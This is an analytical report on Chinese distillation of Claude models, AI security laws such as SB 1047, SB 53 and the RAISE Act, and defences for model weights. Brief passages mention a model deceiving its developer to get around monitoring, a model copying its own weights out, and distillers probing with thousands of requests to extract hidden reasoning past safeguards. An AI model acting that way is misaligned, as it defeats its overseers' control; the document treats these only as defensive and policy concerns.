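DeepSeek's count of exchanges with Claude for two weeks in July is 80 times its February total, so its use of Claude is no longer negligible. Lambert may still have been right about V4, because it came out in April and the July exchanges could only have helped a later model.

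The result for Alibaba is hard to believe as an amount of training text, because it would equal a quarter to more than half of the 6 trillion tokens used to pre-train the smaller Olmo 3 model. Either the average exchange was much shorter than Lambert assumed or most of the text never became training data, and both are likely. A coding assistant resends the whole conversation at every step, so the same text can appear in dozens of exchanges while each new answer is short.

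Anthropic's own descriptions also show that many exchanges had other purposes. Z.ai used most of its three million exchanges over ten days in June to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba had Claude help with its internal software, its practice tasks for reinforcement learning and its research on model design. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's, saving at least some of them for training. (This could also distort tests of Kimi that go through Moonshot's own service, though testers can avoid the problem by running the published weights.)

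But even at a tenth of Lambert's rate, the exchanges in the February report would have given Moonshot and MiniMax 16 to 41 billion tokens, at least about as many as Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into its small student models. The Chinese companies therefore had enough text for distillation to matter, though Lambert warns that the quantity of text is a crude guide to how much it improved their models.

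### Turning the benefit into months

Epoch AI has published the only real attempt at a number. It asked whether companies with a tenth of their rivals' computing power could make up the difference, and guessed that distillation lets them reach similar broad ability with several times less. Epoch AI calls this a weak guess. It rests on three comparisons:

- Small Qwen models distilled from R1 matched the scores of models that had used far more pre-training computation. The saving was several-fold on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test.
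- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so six is an upper limit on what distillation contributed there.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56 percent of comparisons.

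The mini models probably make distillation through an API look more effective than it is, because OpenAI can train them on the full output probabilities of its own models, while an outsider gets only text. Epoch AI also notes that the mini models do worse on other benchmarks, often those that require recalling facts.

A gain in efficiency can be converted into time with a simple formula. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses it. If the frontier's effective compute grows r-fold every year, a g-fold gain is worth:

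months = 12 × log(g) / log(r)

The table is an illustration. The growth rates are assumptions chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Gain from distillation | Growth of 4 times a year | 10 times a year | 30 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.0 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 3 times | 9.5 months | 5.7 months | 3.9 months |
| 5 times | 13.9 months | 8.4 months | 5.7 months |

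If growth is tenfold a year, a threefold gain from distillation saves about six months. Chinese models are now three to five months behind on broad public measures, so without distillation they would be about nine to 11 months behind. A tenfold shortage of chips would by itself put a developer 12 months behind, and a threefold gain from distillation would cut that to just over six. That is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. The match is weak evidence, though, because other growth rates would give different results and the tenfold shortage is a rough figure for two small companies.

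The calculation also assumes that a company would not replace distillation with anything. If Millidge and Xu are right, it would spend more on human experts and on its own model's attempts, and would recover some of the lost months. Six months is therefore better read as the initial setback than as a permanent loss. On these assumptions, distillation could account for more than half of the gap between where Chinese models are and where they would be with fewer chips and no other help. Most of their ability still comes from pre-training and reinforcement learning on the companies' own chips.

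### Could Claude Fable 5 have produced Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 is a good test of how much distillation explains, because the American agencies say it was distilled partly from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, which scaling01 counts as 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.

Fable 5 was available for only about half of that time. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* reports that Anthropic disabled the model in June after three days online. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, says it returned on 1 July. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he told TechCrunch nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Including the three days in June, Moonshot had about 18 days to use Fable 5, and it needed some of that time to test the finished model.

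How much could it do in 18 days? The answer differs for each stage of training.

Moonshot must have done most or all of K3's pre-training before Fable 5 existed. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply that its pre-training took 54 days on 2,048 chips. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, 2.8 times as many as V3, so the same chips would need about 150 days to process the same amount of text. Moonshot may have had more or faster chips, but it could not have started pre-training in June and finished in time for the later stages.

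There was enough time to collect answers and fine-tune on them. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges between May and July come to about 250,000 a day, which would be 4.5 million in 18 days if it had sent them all to Fable 5. Lambert says that fine-tuning sets usually have about a million questions. Fine-tuning is also quick. At DeepSeek's assumed price, V3's whole post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, or less than three hours on the same 2,048 chips.

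Reinforcement learning makes the schedule very tight. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine specialist models of its own, three for each of three fields, and then combined them into one student. It created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which a model can practise, for training and evaluation. R1-Zero, a much simpler project, took about eight days of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. If K3's specialists had started from Fable's answers, Moonshot would have had to train and merge them all within days.

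Fable 5 could therefore have supplied a late addition to K3, such as extra examples for one field or a judge for some of the answers, but not its foundation. Lambert thinks Fable 5 likely had no effect. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi says he believes Moonshot did distil Claude, probably mostly Fable, but calls this "nothing close to the whole story". He adds that Moonshot would have done it even for a small benefit.

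Anthropic's September report also casts some doubt on the accusation. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos, a related model that Anthropic has withheld. That case seems to be Z.ai's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills, which Z.ai gave up because of the model's safeguards. In the Moonshot case, Anthropic says the vast majority of the relayed customer requests went to Opus, an older line of models. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but the company had good reason to publicise a link between Fable and K3 if it had found one.

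It is much more plausible that Moonshot distilled older Claude models, since it had been collecting their answers for months. That would support Anthropic's general claim about distillation but undermine the claim about Fable.

K3's performance doesn't require a special explanation either. As thezvi points out, its provisional score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. It also has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot reports that K3 uses computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. At tenfold growth a year, that gain is worth nearly five months, about the same as a threefold gain from distillation. But American developers also became more efficient in the same period, so the improvement didn't shorten the lag by that much.

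K3's first place on a coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5, is compatible with a good deal of distillation, because a distilled model can surpass its teacher after further reinforcement learning. Some people drew a stronger conclusion from the result, including Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, which owns the leaderboard. He told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

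### Did Chinese progress slow when access narrowed?

If Chinese developers depended heavily on answers from American models, their progress should have slowed whenever those answers became harder to get. American companies have restricted access in several ways, but none of the restrictions is a clean test of this prediction.

Chinese progress did not visibly slow after OpenAI and Google hid their models' reasoning traces, although Lambert considers answers without the traces very hard to train on. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start, and DeepSeek still released R1 four months later. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning to users and then hid it, probably for fear of distillation, in Lambert's opinion. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 finds that the leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. The Epoch Capabilities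 Index shows no such surge: Z.ai gained 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and at least 18.1 for Anthropic.

These trends can't measure the value of hidden reasoning, because Chinese developers kept finding ways to recover it. Anthropic describes one developer that tried more than 12,000 different requests. Most failed, but the developer then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

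Chinese developers also used resellers to get round Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, which covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies too. Anthropic counted far more exchanges in its September report than in its February one. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but Chinese developers clearly still had access.

Withheld models offer a better test. Anthropic doesn't sell Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 to the public because of their hacking ability, and it says it has seen no attempt to distil them. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but its safeguards block much hacking work. Chinese developers therefore had little or no access to the best model for distilling hacking skills, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a model from June, in the UK AI Security Institute's October tests.

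This is fairly good evidence that a Chinese developer can catch up in an important skill within months without copying the leading model. It doesn't show that Moonshot could have done so without learning from any American model. When Fable's safeguards hindered Z.ai's researchers, they switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Moonshot could have used similar sources. If Anthropic is right that general reasoning carries over into hacking, even answers about other subjects could have improved the hacking skill of Moonshot's model.

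The longer record is no easier to interpret. SCSP's approximate readings of the Epoch Capabilities Index put the gap between American and Chinese models at 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the large distillation campaigns that Anthropic has counted, and the gap then widened while, according to the agencies, distillation was under way. But Chinese developers could have distilled earlier models without anyone counting, and rapid American progress in 2025 could have widened the gap despite distillation. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmarks can't separate Chinese engineering from the benefit of training on American models' answers.

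The only reported slowdown is the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which an anonymous source partly blamed on better safeguards. Z.ai is an independent developer, so its delay is what we would expect if Xu is right, but we can't tell from one delay whether the setback is temporary. Moonshot, another independent developer, released K3.1 Pro on 23 October, about seven weeks after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 made Claude's hidden reasoning harder to extract. Moonshot may have collected what it needed before that change.

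## What security did SB 1047 require, and what replaced it?

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to protect those models against skilled attackers, including foreign states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish how they secure their model weights, but neither sets a minimum standard. The most detailed rules are now in a voluntary European code.

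The bill was meant to prevent disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, not to preserve an American lead over China. It would have directly addressed the theft of model weights, but done little about the other ways Chinese developers get help from American technology.

### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

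DeepSeek's V3, which came out three months after the veto, would have been far too small. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at about 250 billion operations each:

250 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.7 × 10^24 operations

That is a 27th of the limit. At V3's cost per operation, a model that just reached 10^26 operations would have cost about $144 million, so the two tests set a similar bar at the time. But computing gets cheaper, and at half the price the same model would have cost $72 million and fallen outside the law.

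An earlier version of the bill also covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if developers could reasonably expect them to perform as well as larger ones, according to the California State Senate's analysis. The legislature later dropped this test, which might have covered unusually efficient models.

### What developers would have had to do

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". These had to prevent unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe modifications, such as removing its safeguards. The timing matters because a thief can also use weights from a model that is still in training. The developer had to review its protections every year.

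The protections had to match the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats". The bill defined such a threat as an adversary with the skill and money to combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception, typically to get inside an organisation's computer systems and stay there. The definition named no country, but it fits a state intelligence agency well.

The bill didn't list specific measures such as encryption. Developers had to consider industry practice and federal guidance, write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request. Other duties supported this one:

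- Incident reports. A developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about the theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them. The clock started when the developer had good reason to believe it had happened. But the duty applied only if the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something comparably grave.
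- Audits. From 2026 an outside auditor had to check compliance every year, including the developer's internal controls. The developer had to publish a redacted report.
- Whistleblowers. Developers could not stop employees from reporting violations to the state, or punish them for it. They also had to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers.
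- Identity checks. Operators of very large computing clusters had to record who their customers were and how they paid, assess whether they meant to train a covered model, and be able to shut them down.

The attorney general could sue a developer for a violation that caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

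### Which routes to China it would have reached

SB 1047 covered the theft of model weights. A developer with poor security would have violated the bill even if nothing had been stolen. But the bill provided no way to recover stolen weights. It required developers to be able to shut down their models, but this applied only to copies they controlled.

SB 1047 would have protected models from insiders, but not the knowledge of how to build them. Its security duty would have covered an employee copying weights without permission. The bill had no specific protection for documents about chips and data centres, such as those taken by Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets from Google, or for training methods of the kind OpenAI's staff discussed on the forum that a hacker entered in 2023.

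SB 1047 required developers to report accidental leaks of model weights, covering the model itself and any copies "controlled by the developer". It is unclear whether a copy on a customer's computers would have counted, which matters because in the Mistral case an early customer's employee leaked the model.

Unauthorised distillation is the hardest case to place under the bill. Using tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts looks like "unauthorized access" in the ordinary sense, and training a competitor on the answers looks like "misuse", but the bill defined neither term. It also tied the required protections to the model's risks, by which it meant disasters, not lost sales. A model trained on another model's answers didn't count as its "derivative" either, because the bill's definition covered only copies.

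One clause came closer to covering distillation. It required a developer's testing procedure to address the possibility that someone could use its model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause critical harm. Distillation could fit that description only if the student model was itself above the bill's size and cost limits, so the bill probably didn't require defences against ordinary distillation. The case for including distillation would have been stronger where a rival was copying dangerous skills, as Z.ai tried to do with Claude Fable 5's hacking ability.

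SB 1047 would have let developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, including people in China, unless the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But developers would also have had to take reasonable care that derivatives of their models did not cause critical harm. Unlike the security duty, this duty was not limited to copies the developer controlled, so it would have covered derivatives of published weights, even though a developer can't supervise what others do with those weights.

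How far that responsibility went is unclear because the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out the cheap fine-tuning that most people do, which the legislature may not have intended.

The identity checks would have caught few Chinese companies renting American chips. They would have applied only to clusters with a maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips counting 16-bit operations, or 50,000 counting 8-bit operations, and the bill didn't say which to count. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A customer could even have trained a covered model on a cluster too small for the checks. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, this would have taken about five months on 20,000 H800s.

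SB 1047 didn't forbid cluster operators from serving Chinese customers. The federal rule of November 2026 is much stricter, with a licensing limit equal to about 760 H800s. The bill also didn't say whether it applied to clusters outside California, and the state would have had trouble enforcing it in a country such as Malaysia.

### The argument about China in 2024

Supporters of the bill said that AI companies with weak security were handing their work to America's rivals. Ding's arrest in March 2024 and the New York Times's revelation of the OpenAI break-in that July gave them examples while the legislature was considering the bill. A legal duty also has a good economic justification. A company that loses its weights bears only part of the damage, because a foreign army or intelligence agency could use them against everyone else. The company may therefore spend less on security than would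 be best for the country.

Opponents said the bill would help China by slowing American developers and discouraging them from publishing open models. OpenAI and many people in Silicon Valley opposed it (Gluck 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). After the veto, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled AI innovation and put California's place as the global hub of innovation at great risk. This was a general economic argument, but anyone who accepts it would also expect Chinese developers to gain.

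The two sides were partly arguing about different sections of the bill. Opponents feared a slowdown mainly because of the testing duties and the liability for harm. A company already spending $100 million to train a model could afford to protect it, and the legislature could have kept the security duty without the rest.

The worry about open models had more substance, because the bill would have made developers responsible for other people's copies of their models. But its thresholds were high. By Meta's own count, its largest open model in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took just under 4 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the limit. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025 even though SB 1047 had been vetoed. The bill might still have done harm, but the veto was not enough to keep America ahead in open models.

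Another objection was that no company can reliably keep out a determined state. This is probably true, since Chinese hackers have broken into defence contractors and major telecoms companies. But the bill required only reasonable protections, so a company could have lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service without breaking the law.

That answer leaves open what counts as reasonable against such an attacker. Under the bill, courts would have had to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. The last factor could have protected a developer with weak security if its competitors were no better. State guidance, due from 2027, might have raised the standard.

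### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so a law about large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would impose strict rules on large systems even for basic tasks, and did not consider whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

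He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and he thought the state had a role in matters of national security. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. The message mentions neither China nor the security of model weights.

His criticism of size limits looks stronger in one respect since DeepSeek showed how much a relatively cheap model could do. But it is a weaker argument against the security duty, because thieves have the most to gain from the models that cost the most to build. Size and cost are therefore a sensible guide to which weights need guarding.

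### SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and has no cost threshold. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

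Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably means unpublished, so it would include the weights of models the developer sells through an API.

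The law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about whether they do. A company therefore breaks the law if it promises strong security and neglects it, but it may comply by promising little and doing little. Developers can black out details to protect their cybersecurity, which is sensible but limits what outsiders can judge.

SB 53 protects employees who report problems, but it doesn't require an annual audit. Developers only have to describe how they use outside experts to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The law also doesn't require operators of computing clusters to check their customers' identities.

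### New York's RAISE Act

New York first passed a law much closer to SB 1047, then replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. The original, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required developers to describe their protections against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". They also had to report theft of model weights within 72 hours if the theft provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

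The original also covered distillation, though it didn't protect frontier models from being distilled. It counted a smaller model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek put V3's cost at $5.6 million, just over that threshold. Even if DeepSeek had made V3 by distilling an American frontier model, the law would have applied only if DeepSeek had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models and V3 was developed, deployed or operating in New York.

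Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the clause on distilled models. Its provision on unreleased weights is nearly identical to California's, except that developers must describe their practices "in detail". The final law also leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

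### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to explain how. Companies can follow the code or show in another way that they comply. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

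The security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is far more specific than anything in American law. A company that signs it must keep a register of every device that stores model weights and set up alerts that detect copying to unapproved devices. It must also encrypt stored weights, limit how many people can access them and run background checks on those who can. The company may substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose. It must describe its measures and justify any substitutes in a report to the EU's AI Office.

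The code is less demanding than SB 1047 about which attackers a company must guard against. Each company sets its own "Security Goal", which must cover criminals and other non-state attackers, insiders and "other expected threat actors". A company could leave out foreign states if it did not expect them to attack, although that would be hard to justify for a frontier model.

The security commitment for a model also ends once anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense, since few people would steal a model worse than one they could get free. But Chinese open-weight models are now about three months behind the best closed ones on one broad measure, so the commitment might last only a few months for each new model. The code doesn't explain how to compare two models when each is better at different things.

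### When a theft becomes reportable

The five sets of rules differ sharply on when a developer must tell the authorities that someone has taken its weights.

| Rules | Status | When theft is reportable | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | It demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, original | Replaced in March 2026 | It gives evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
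| SB 53 | Law | It results in death or injury | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | It results in death or injury | 72 hours |
| EU code | Voluntary | It is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

Both current state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Suppose a Chinese intelligence agency copied an American company's best model and used it only for spying. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act would require the company to report the theft, however valuable the model was, because nobody had been hurt. Under SB 1047, whether the company had to report it would have depended on how dangerous the model was. The company could hardly have denied the danger if it had been withholding the model because of its hacking ability, but it might have denied that an ordinary chatbot was dangerous.

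The European code would probably require a company to report the theft of its model weights within five days, since it lists the copying of weights as an example of a serious breach. But the duty applies when the "involvement" of a company's model led to the breach, wording that fits a model copying its own weights out better than a spy stealing them.

The state laws also seem stricter about a model's misconduct than about theft by people. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even when nobody is hurt, but it has no such duty when a human thief deceives it.

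The public would learn little from these reports anyway, because both states keep them confidential. California will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028, but these summaries are unlikely to settle whether China has stolen a frontier model.

### Proposals in Congress

Federal law punishes people who steal trade secrets, as it did Ding, but no federal statute requires AI developers to meet a security standard for their weights. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for assessing national security risks and ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The export restrictions that the Commerce Department put on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that month governed who could receive them, not how well Anthropic had to guard them.

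Members of Congress put forward several broader proposals in 2026:

- A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.
- A House bill from the same month would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
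- The FRONTIER Act could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, in the view of Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.
- A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state laws.

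Mills also mentions an American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, which would reportedly impose some mandatory requirements. Another bill, from October, would develop federal guidance against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

It is unclear whether any of these proposals would make developers protect their weights. A general duty of care might, if courts decided that it includes guarding dangerous models against theft. But a federal law that overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without adding its own security duty could remove even the requirement to publish a plan.

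## How well are model weights protected now?

No American law sets a minimum standard for guarding model weights, so each company decides how much security to pay for. Anthropic says its weights are well protected against most attackers, but it doesn't claim it could keep out a determined state. Probably no company could. RAND, an American research organisation, judged in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against such an attacker with off-the-shelf products and standard methods. The work that might change this is still mostly drafts and prototypes.

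### RAND's five levels

RAND's study is still a common standard for judging how well model weights are protected. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 classes of attack. They defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. Each level includes the security measures from the levels below it.

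| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as two-step login and records of access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, with every copy monitored; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Approval by several people; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
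| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; encryption during use; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone who has access |

The top two levels differ more in the effort behind an attack than in the country it comes from. According to RAND, the leading states can mount more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5. Whether level 4 security would stop Chinese hackers therefore depends partly on how much the Chinese government wants the model.

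RAND is also less confident about level 5. A system at levels 1 to 4 should "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to stop, but a system qualifies for level 5 if someone could plausibly claim it would stop most of them. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. A company's level therefore reflects expert opinion about its defences rather than a measurement of how well they work.

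### How the main defences work

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights, because a thief who bribes an employee or steals a password gets only the access that employee had. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access must fall to the low tens, but others considered that unnecessary or impractical. Restricted software makes tight limits more practical. Most work with a model doesn't require a full copy of its weights, so researchers can run or fine-tune it through a program that doesn't let them copy the files.

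Requiring two people to approve a request stops a dishonest employee from copying the weights alone. The rule is weaker if colleagues approve each other's requests as a favour, much as one of Linwei Ding's colleagues at Google scanned his badge for him.

Vetting makes dishonest insiders less likely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for level 5, proposes five tiers of staff. People in the highest tiers would be interviewed, as would their references, and would accept close monitoring, as well as some restrictions after they left. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the best a private employer can do, but are unsure whether it would be enough without the government's help.

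Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before computing with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the chip that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step, although in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues point out two remaining gaps. The protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the computer's main processor, and chip makers' security claims don't cover physical attacks.

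Companies can also protect the machines that hold the weights by blocking any software the company hasn't checked and signed. Running less software on a machine leaves fewer flaws for an attacker to find.

None of these defences has to be perfect if an attacker must get past several of them. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If each layer had a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, two would fail together 1 percent of the time and four 0.01 percent. But the failures may not be independent, because a trusted insider may already be past several layers. Lohn adds that layered defence breaks down against an AI attacker that keeps probing and learning where the weaknesses are.

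### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are unusual secrets because the files are so large. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a company might therefore cap the data leaving its servers so tightly that even an attacker who fully controlled the servers couldn't get the weights out. Customers could still receive answers, because text takes up little space.

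For example, a closed model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each, would take up 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. Through a link capped at 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take:

22.4 trillion bits ÷ 10 million bits per second = 2.24 million seconds, or about 26 days

That gives the company almost four weeks to notice. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if the other defences fail or nobody detects the attack.

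The main difficulty is that the cap can't be lower than the traffic customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. That requires about 93 megabits a second, a speed at which a thief could copy out the model in the example in less than three days. A reader replied that a thief who used the whole link would cut off every customer, which the company would certainly notice. A thief who used only 5 percent of it would need 56 days. The cap therefore works best with good monitoring and little spare capacity. Compressing the answers, as the post suggests, would allow a lower cap.

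Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could cut the time to transfer stolen model weights from months to days by compressing them.

A cap also protects only the copies behind it, not one on a portable drive or on a customer's computers, which is where Mistral's model leaked from. Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful and nearly free, while others said they wouldn't work and would badly hamper legitimate use.

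A cap also can't protect research secrets. At 3,000 characters a page, the 14,000 pages that Ding took from Google would pass through the 10-megabit link in about half a minute. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to these secrets but warns that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic introduced a set of protections it calls ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They include more than 100 security controls, such as two-person approval for access to weights, a list of permitted software and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. The controls mainly target sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. That goal is closest to RAND's level 3, although Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

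Anthropic's earlier policy also committed it to strengthen security as its models became more capable, and implied that it would pause development if it couldn't. In February 2026 the company dropped both promises but kept its existing protections. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, explain that security at RAND's level 4 is now only Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry. They add that the old promises were never firm, because a footnote let the company lower its standards if competitors didn't match them. On balance, they prefer the new policy because it is more honest than a promise Anthropic wouldn't have kept.

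Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version) justifies the change by arguing that if one company stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This argument is only partly convincing for theft. If a rival has an equally good model and guards it poorly, Chinese spies can steal that one, and Anthropic's extra spending achieves little. But when Anthropic has the best model, only Anthropic can protect it. The policy partly covers this case, since Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead with a model that can do the work of its research staff, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control.

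Stronger security may arrive after it is needed. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 security for any company whose models can automate AI research. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, says its own models could plausibly do this as soon as early 2027. But the roadmap's target date for broadly strengthening the company's internal security is 1 July 2027, and it describes its targets as goals rather than hard commitments. The draft level 5 standard is intended to make that level achievable for companies by 2028 or 2029.

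Anthropic has also changed its mind, at least partly, about isolated networks. In May it doubted they would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put much less effort into the physical security these networks would need. Another prototype checks that outgoing answers come from a particular set of weights, which could make a data cap more effective by exposing traffic that isn't a genuine answer.

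### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't verify most of this. Anthropic's 2025 announcement lists types of control, but not how many people can access the weights or how tight the data limits are. The company also redacts parts of its roadmap and risk reports, partly to avoid helping attackers. That reason is sensible, but the redactions leave the public relying on the company's own account, as Williams and Freund point out.

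Outside review will only partly fill this gap. Anthropic's policy requires this review when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must be experts in testing models for dangerous capabilities, a different skill from testing a company's security. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

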